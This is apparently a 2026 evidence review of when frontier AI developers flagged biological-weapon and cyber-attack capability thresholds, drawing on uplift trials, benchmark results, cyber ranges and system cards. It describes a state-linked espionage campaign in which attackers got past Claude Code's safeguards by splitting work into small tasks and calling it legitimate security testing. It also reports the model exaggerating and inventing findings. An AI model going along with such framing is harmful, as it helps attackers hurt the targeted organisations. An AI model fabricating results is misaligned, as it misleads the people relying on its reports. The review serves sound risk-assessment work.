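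Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. It had developed two long tasks with SecureBio and other contractors, and it treated a score below 50% as grounds for ruling the threshold out and a score above 80% as grounds for ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Sonnet 3.7 had done so on 18, and Anthropic had set 27 as the level of concern.

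Outside bodies contributed to the decision in other areas covered by the same threshold. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by UK AISI and its American counterpart. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only general results with the company.

Ho and Berg, who reviewed the evidence from outside the companies, concluded that the developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying its ASL-3 safeguards, because the danger remained plausible and the tests could not rule it out.

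Ho and Berg could say less about other developers. Anthropic had described ten biological tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI had described four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg thought o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how it would have done in a trial like Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Meta had run them on earlier models.

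Ho and Berg also described two objections that the tests did not answer. Sceptics argue that making a pathogen requires both manual skill, which people learn only by practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought the first objection was somewhat overstated but expected that only trials in real laboratories could address it fully.

### Evidence that the flags came late

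Brent and McKelvey (2025) rejected the sceptics' first objection in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, which appeared one day before Epoch AI's review. RAND published the final version in December 2025. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about how to recover a live virus in the laboratory, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that these models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. If they are right, Anthropic's flag came at least four months late and OpenAI's came at least six months late.

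Much of Brent and McKelvey's argument is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people supposedly cannot get from written instructions. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. From this case and from past efforts to write down how to produce viruses, they work out what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a model can put it into words.

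The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined person can get further than sceptics expect, but weaker evidence about AI, because he did not use a language model. The conversations show that two well-informed people could get accurate answers, but not whether a novice would ask the right questions, follow the answers correctly or do better than with a textbook.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a controlled study in which the institute asked people without a scientific background to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

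Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. With this odds ratio, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group using models would have. If 50% had, about 82% would have. Either would be a large improvement, and the interval excludes the possibility that the models made no difference. RAND and OpenAI found no such clear effect in their January 2024 experiments.

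According to the same report, the institute tested the first model that beat human experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024. By late 2025, every leading model it tested could do this, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who averaged 44% on the biology questions. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute checked some of them in a laboratory. Models did not outperform experts on questions that included photographs of an experiment until mid-2025.

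By these measures, the flags came about a year after models passed experts at written troubleshooting, about six months after they could write a feasible protocol, and at about the same time as they passed experts at interpreting photographs. Cai, who works on biological tests at SecureBio, described a similar trend in a talk titled *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Cai said that over two years, models had outperformed human experts on many biological tests, several of which were close to saturation. SecureBio had confirmed in a laboratory that some of the protocols worked, according to the talk.

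The institute found clearer limits in models' ability to design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. Models could retrieve the sequences they needed from online databases, even when the instructions were general, but they struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

The institute published the least detail about its most direct claim on novices. It says that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It did not report how novices without a model did on the same tasks. The participants who used the model more may also have been more persistent, and so more likely to succeed anyway.

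### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site ran a trial with such a comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The two groups spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks.

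Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. Hong and colleagues registered the design and the main measure of success before the work began.

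The trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's flag because participants could use Claude Opus 4, which was released five weeks before the trial started. They could also use OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent, the product that OpenAI flagged.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

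Other measures favoured the group with models. Its members succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without models. That difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21.

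After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. They estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This analysis deserves less weight than the main measure because the researchers chose it after the trial.

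The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes on the task that involved DNA sequences. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, in contrast to UK AISI's finding.

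### What the null result can and cannot settle

Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. Far fewer did. With only nine people finishing in all, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A trial with nine successes that finds no significant effect does not refute a precautionary flag, because it does not rule out the capability. However, the upper end of the interval makes an effect larger than 2.62-fold on a typical task unlikely, which is evidence against the most alarming view of the 2025 models.

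The written thresholds contain no number for how much help would be dangerous, so they can't settle whether 2.62 is low enough. The closest figure is the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable in its own trial. The laboratory result is just below that, so on a generous reading Anthropic could have used this evidence to rule the threshold out for Opus 4. But the 2.8 refers to scores for written plans, while the 2.62 refers to the chance of completing one laboratory task. An attacker has to complete many tasks, and small gains could multiply. Three successive 1.42-fold gains would come to about 2.9. Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, so their data show no sign of such compounding, though with so few successes it would have been hard to detect.

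The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that made the work easier and in ways that made it harder. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which are hard for an attacker to obtain. But they had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home and had received only four hours of training in using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

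The two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The Forum's members include the developers whose models were tested. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design or execution, and the blinding and advance registration limit what a funder could have influenced.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests run on the model alone, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses involving AI. Demonstrations, such as Brent and McKelvey's conversations, have no rank of their own. SecureBio regards them as a way to present evidence and thinks better evidence should support them. By this ordering, the Active Site trial counts for more than any benchmark score or written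 protocol, and SecureBio calls it the only laboratory trial so far that was large enough.

SecureBio adds that a trial deserves this rank only if its designers get the details right, including the number and background of participants, the difficulty of the tasks and the time allowed. Otherwise people may read the result as "no risk" when it means "this design can't see the risk". The low completion rate in the Active Site trial is this kind of problem.

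A good benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions, and researchers might manage only one a year. SecureBio proposes using each trial to make benchmarks more informative. Researchers would record where a model misled participants, then use an inexpensive test to check whether newer models make the same mistake. SecureBio develops such benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them, but its argument does not depend on benchmarks being better than trials.

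The trial's null result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model released a year later. A better model might avoid the errors with DNA sequences that held participants back in 2025, and people may also have become better at using models. A positive result would be more likely to still apply. As a reader commenting on SecureBio's article observed, if one model gives people substantial help, a more capable successor presumably does too.

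The evidence suggests that the 2025 flags were about on time or slightly late as precautions. By the end of 2024, models could write feasible protocols and beat experts at troubleshooting, and a developer would have struggled to rule out serious help to novices from written tests alone. The flags would have been premature as findings that novices could already do much more in a laboratory, and the best trial still does not support that claim. Anthropic could not have waited for that trial, because the results appeared almost nine months after its flag.

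### Novel weapons in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, and said it would do so by default unless it saw compelling evidence to the contrary. By then, it had stopped basing its judgment about novices on a close reading of each test. It was harder to judge whether the model could replace a leading specialist and so reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

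Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic thought the model was too weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts, although it might be able to do so in a few areas. Anthropic also said Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team developing a novel biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success.

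That last statement would have been harder to reconcile with a "no" under the threshold's previous wording. According to *CB Threat Models*, unofficial notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model then reached CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Materially improving an expert team's chances sounds close to significant help, but the old definition required greater damage, so Mythos 5 would not necessarily have met it. Because the wording changed, the "no" in April and the "no" in June were answers to different questions.

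The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from a beneficial exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that such work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

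Anthropic saw this as a sign that Mythos 5 could let generalists stand in for specialists on at least some tasks. With only six pairs, the result could be luck. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Every pair also had access to the model, so the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

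Other exercises suggested that the models still had limits. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of AI models, worked on scenarios for a catastrophic attack, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Expert testers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But they also found that it invented citations and data, chose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and began with optimistic plans that they had to make it revise.

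Anthropic said that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting around its restrictions on the model's advanced biological abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights. It did not believe that states were making this a priority. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

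In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and judged its chemical and biological risk to be no higher than that of Mythos 5. In September, it said the same about the thresholds for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

Outsiders took part in much of this work but made no judgment of their own. Deloitte's specialists probed Mythos 5, SecureBio supplied tests, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics provided two tasks on unpublished biological data. Anthropic weighed the results and made the decision. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also lists an exercise by CAISI, a government evaluator, in which testers tried to draw dangerous help from the model. That exercise was for ASL-4, the level that covered novel weapons before CB-2. But MCNAIR's September review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment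 of that model's chemical and biological abilities, although outside groups had examined a near-final version for other risks.

MCNAIR agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. Its main concern was that the conclusion depended on so few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three of them assessing help with chemical weapons. It also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. MCNAIR estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic allowed the model. With more computing resources, the model might have scored better and made CB-2 harder to rule out.

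RAND has tested one ability relevant to CB-2, independently of any developer's decision. Specialised software can help scientists design biological molecules, but using it well normally takes expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate such tools. The agents managed the first steps, which could lower the barrier for people without that expertise. Operating a design tool still falls far short of replacing a leading weapons specialist. Lee and colleagues recommended separate tests of what agents can design.

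Published work may not include everything that governments know. The UK AI Security Institute says it assesses models against developers' own risk thresholds and withholds details of high-risk tests, so it may hold an unpublished view on novel weapons.

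## Cyber attack up to OpenAI's first High rating in February 2026

Cyber attack is easier to test than biology because the whole attempt happens on computers, and software can check whether it worked. Testers don't need to recruit novices or equip a laboratory, so outside evaluators could publish results on one model after another through 2024 and 2025. Developers took longer to announce that a model had reached a cyber threshold. Google reported an alert in spring 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, nearly seven months after its first biology flag.

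### From single puzzles to simulated networks

The most common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. The tester hides a short piece of text, called the flag, in a file or on a server, and the model has to find and use a weakness to retrieve it. The puzzles range from ones meant for school pupils to ones that take experts hours.

In one puzzle from a 2025 competition, a service encrypted messages three times, using a different five-character key each time. Each key had 36⁵, or about 60 million, possible values, so guessing all three together would have meant trying about 2 × 10²³ combinations. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 avoided this search. It sent a message that the service split into two identical blocks. The first layer of encryption turned both into the same scrambled block, so combining the two outputs cancelled that layer out. GPT-5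 could then search for the second and third keys separately, match the results, and find the first key last. The three searches take about 180 million steps in total, which an ordinary computer finishes in minutes.

Solving this puzzle takes skill, but its author chose the target and guaranteed that it had a weakness. An attacker on a company's network must choose a target without knowing whether it has one. Puzzles are therefore more useful for ruling out an ability than for proving it. Google argued in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that family of models, that poor performance on such puzzles rules out an ability to automate whole attacks. A model that performs poorly could still give a human attacker substantial help by speeding up parts of an attack that the puzzles leave out. Google therefore built a second set of 48 challenges around four skills: researching a target,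 writing attack tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden.

A cyber range tests whether a model can link such skills together. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a range with 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. It estimates that humans would need 20 hours to finish it.

Long chains are hard to complete even for a model that is good at each step. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each step, independently of the others and with no second tries, it would complete all 32 steps about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 90% per step, it would do so about 3% of the time. Real models can retry failed steps, so their odds are better than this, but the calculation shows how a model can do well on puzzles and still fail on a range.

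Completing a cyber range is easier than attacking a well-defended organisation. UK AISI's ranges had no defenders responding to the attack, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Completing one shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a tester allows. Google allows up to 50 and counts a challenge as solved if any one succeeds. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge 26% of the time with 10 attempts and 78% of the time with 50. UK AISI's recent figures are averages over all attempts, so they aren't comparable with Google's.

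### What the government institutes found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first cyber results in May 2024, alongside its early findings on chemistry and biology. It tested five publicly available models on 83 public puzzles for school pupils, 12 public puzzles for university students, and 10 puzzles of its own. The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles, with three attempts at each. On the university puzzles, they could sometimes figure out how an unfamiliar file worked, but they made no progress on any other kind of problem. They did about as well on the institute's private puzzles as on the public ones, so they had probably not just memorised published solutions.

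In late 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) jointly tested two models before release. They published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. The US institute used 40 public challenges. UK AISI used 47, including 32 private ones, and reported scores for "apprentice" tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience.

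| Model tested | US institute, all tasks | UK institute, apprentice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 29%) |
| o1 | 45% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 46%) |

o1 did best in the American test, where it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved, but it fell behind in the British one. The version that the institutes received had trouble using tools. They adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a better-prepared version might score higher.

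The British scores also suggest how much results depended on elicitation. UK AISI compared o1 with the same four models it had compared in November. The best of the four scored 36% in November and 46% in December on challenge sets of the same size and make-up, a change as large as any difference between models in the table. Chance may explain part of the rise, but better prompts and tools probably helped too.

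Even the higher score was far below the developers' thresholds. A model that fails more than half of apprentice-level tasks is unlikely to be able to automate an attack on a hardened target. The results, which the institutes shared with Anthropic and OpenAI before the releases, gave both companies some outside support for treating their 2024 models as below any dangerous level.

In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023. It also found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. It later wrote that no model had done so before April 2025.

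UK AISI has made its tests harder over time, so the 46% from December 2024 and the later 50% probably come from different sets of tasks, and the small gap between them may understate progress. The first expert-level successes are better evidence of progress because earlier models had not completed any tasks at that level.

The institute found less progress on long attacks. It reported results for the first three of nine stages in one of its ranges. Models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the three but rarely completed the other two. The institute also showed that its scores might be too low. Two weeks of work on the tools and prompts around a leading model raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

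### GPT-5 against human teams

In 2025, Reworr and colleagues at Palisade, an outside research group that tests AI systems' ability to carry out cyber attacks, entered GPT-5 in three live competitions. They gave each challenge to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and if a solution from ChatGPT failed, they showed it the error message. In one of the year's hardest events, GPT-5 finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. It came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two. The organisers had written new challenges for each event, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

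Reworr and colleagues wrote that AI now outperformed "93% of human experts" in elite competitions. This overstates the result, because any team that solved at least one challenge counted as a competitor, whether or not its members were experts. Their speed comparison also favours the model, because the clock for human teams started when the organisers published the challenge and included any time they spent on other challenges or away from the competition. GPT-5 solved one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes, while the median human team took almost six hours and the fastest took 25 minutes.

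GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the hardest competition before it fell back, perhaps because it quickly solved the challenges within its reach and then got stuck on the rest. Reworr and colleagues said that AI could not yet carry out a full cyber operation without human guidance. Their result agrees with UK AISI's finding that models had become strong at single problems but remained weak at connecting them.

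### Google's alert in spring 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this broke the company's public commitments. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April but contained no results on dangerous capabilities. By 9 May, Google had added those results and announced that the model had reached the company's alert threshold for cyber uplift.

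A model reached the critical level above this alert if its help could cut the total cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less of what it was with the AI tools of 2024. Google had a separate critical level for autonomy, which a model reached if it could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating them. Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below both levels.

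The March version of the model solved 11 of the 28 medium challenges in Google's newer test and 4 of the 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level for uplift. It decided to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. A version from June solved 14 medium challenges and 6 hard ones, and Google repeated its judgment that the model had reached the alert level but not the critical level.

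These scores support an alert but are weak evidence about the tenfold fall in cost, because nobody measured how much time or money human attackers saved by using Gemini. Part of the model's lead over older ones in the June results may also come from extra attempts, since Google gave it 30 to 50 per challenge and the older models 10 to 30.

### OpenAI's path to High

In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High. Its *GPT-5-Codex System Card*, from September, rated that model stronger in cyber than its predecessors but still below High. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November, also rated its model below High, but OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

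GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag test in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In a report covered by Axios on 10 December, OpenAI said it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. The 27% is hard to reconcile with Palisade's 25th place for GPT-5, unless OpenAI's puzzles were much harder or Palisade's methods helped the model perform better. Palisade used the more powerful GPT-5 Pro for at least some challenges and passed error messages back to it.

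Later in December, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* still rated the company's next coding model below High. The model was OpenAI's best yet on capture-the-flag puzzles, and it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on publicly known flaws in web applications, according to VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI coding grows teeth*. OpenAI's third test was a cyber range. Strong scores on the first two tests would not be enough for a High rating, though critics have argued that company reports often give too little evidence to support ruling out a dangerous capability.

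On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cyber, the first of its models to get that rating. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The rating required extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

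The security company Irregular reported in its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex that the model achieved strong results on narrow, well-defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of longer operations. The model struggled to plan far ahead, adapt to a changing scenario and work out how to avoid detection. Irregular called the High rating "a conservative deployment posture" and thought the model would mainly help moderately skilled attackers, and skilled ones on specific tasks. It found this benefit similar to that from GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High less than two months earlier. The rating therefore probably changed more because OpenAI had become less confident that it could rule out High capability than because the models had suddenly improved.

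### Anthropic and the espionage campaign

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every Forum member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member, but in 2025 its Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold comparable to OpenAI's High. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework sorts cyber risks into tiers and takes account of how new, persistent and automated an attack is, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that these tiers are not explicitly linked to thresholds.

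Anthropic therefore published cyber results without a verdict. Its *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) summarised tests by Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Claude Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at changing its approach when something failed, and it could carry out complex, multi-step attacks. It still had trouble keeping to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles.

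In November 2025, Anthropic reported a real attack in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers divided the work into small tasks and told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a handful of important decisions.

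Several security researchers doubted how much this showed. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses and malicious files, that would let others recognise the campaign and check the company's account. The attackers had mostly used common hacking tools. Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of the work is also weak evidence of how much the model contributed to the outcome, because a model can carry out thousands of routine actions while a person makes the few important decisions. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results.

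The campaign is better evidence of misuse than of a new level of ability. Anthropic said it had detected the operation in mid-September 2025, nearly five months before OpenAI's first High rating for cyber attack. If Anthropic's account is right, people were already using a model for most of the work in a serious operation, but they supplied the direction that models had lacked in tests. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations, but it had no written cyber threshold to compare the attack with.

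### Google, OpenAI and the outside evaluators compared

Google published its alert sometime between 16 April and 9 May 2025, which was 272 to 295 days before OpenAI's High rating. The alert and the rating are different judgments, because Google's alert is designed to go off well before a model reaches its critical level. The two companies' ratings of models from similar dates agree until February 2026.

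| Date | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| April to May 2025 | o3: below High | Gemini 2.5 Pro: alert reached, below critical level |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: below High, but High expected soon | Gemini 3 Pro: alert reached, below critical level |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: treated as High as a precaution | Gemini 3.1 Pro: alert reached, below critical level |

OpenAI's closest equivalent to Google's alert is its warning in November 2025, about six months later, that its models would soon reach High. Within three months of that warning, OpenAI judged that a model had reached High, while Google had still not declared its critical level reached nine months after its alert. Google found stronger cyber capabilities in Gemini 3.1 Pro than in Gemini 3 Pro, but not enough uplift to reach that level, according to a passage from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026)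 reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents.

In February 2026 the two companies were judging different models against different thresholds, so their different verdicts do not show that either misjudged its model. A model can reach OpenAI's High if it can automate finding and using valuable software flaws, even if it cannot run a whole attack. Google's critical level depends on how much harm attackers could add with the model's help. Google had also reworded that level since its first alert. Version 3.0 of its framework, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* quotes it, requires enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" and does not mention a tenfold fall in cost.

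Whether outside evaluators were ahead of OpenAI depends on which dates are compared. In 2025, possibly as early as April, when Google was preparing its alert, UK AISI tested a model that could complete expert-level tasks. The test came up to ten months before OpenAI's High rating, but UK AISI didn't publish the finding until December, after OpenAI had warned that High was close. Palisade published its competition results 90 days before the rating, and OpenAI issued its own forecast within weeks of those results. Anyone relying on published reports would have learned of the rise in cyber attack ability first from Google, then from Palisade and OpenAI at almost the same time.

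None of the outside groups said that a model had crossed a developer's threshold. UK AISI reported success rates and levels of human experience, and Palisade reported a competition ranking. Neither result corresponds to a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack or to the automation of attacks on hardened targets. The outside evidence closest to OpenAI's definition came from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Reworr and colleagues noted that AI systems in the contest found 18 previously unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. But the contestants had built those systems specially for the task, so the result does not show what a general model such as GPT-5 could do by itself.

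The outside evaluators therefore recorded a similar rise at about the same time as the developers, but had no threshold to judge it against. Their results on longer attacks also support OpenAI's decision to call its High rating precautionary. In UK AISI's December report, models still rarely got past the first stage of the range, and GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's scenarios.

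## Cyber attack from Claude Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra

Two months after OpenAI's first High rating for cyber attack, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a long simulated attack from start to finish. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. UK AISI also tested the model and described the same jump in capability as Anthropic. The British government had made the institute's verdict public by 15 April.

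### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that the model could find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw.

Anthropic's evidence of a jump was strongest for writing exploits, which is a separate skill from finding flaws. Its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never turned them into exploits by itself. Given a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash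 each could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, but no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, which means complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

Carlini and colleagues added that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This suggests Mythos Preview could help people who aren't experts, but Anthropic did not say how often such requests failed.

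Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some findings so that readers could later confirm it had them in April. It also paid security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model did.

Anthropic (2026) withheld the finished model from general sale but gave access to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software first. Withholding the model was a stronger public judgment than OpenAI's precautionary High rating in February, which came with a release, although it was not a formal flag.

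### AISI's two sets of results

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on UK AISI's expert-level puzzles. The institute then tested it on The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range. UK AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated network in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps ((10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7), only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

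In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a higher figure of six of ten for the same model on the same range. This figure was for a newer version of the model, which AISI received after the first test. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that is based on industrial systems and that the earlier version had failed to finish.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
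|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The difference between three and six could be luck. If two equally good versions completed nine of 20 attempts between them, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time. However, the newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower and in other tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies it as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. AISI's first published figure therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use.

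On 15 April, before the second test, the government minister Liz Kendall said in an open letter to business leaders that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. AISI's own conclusion applied only to weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered.

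### How fast AISI thought models were improving

AISI also measures progress with a time horizon for cyber tasks, which is how long experts need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over the years, it stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

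In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

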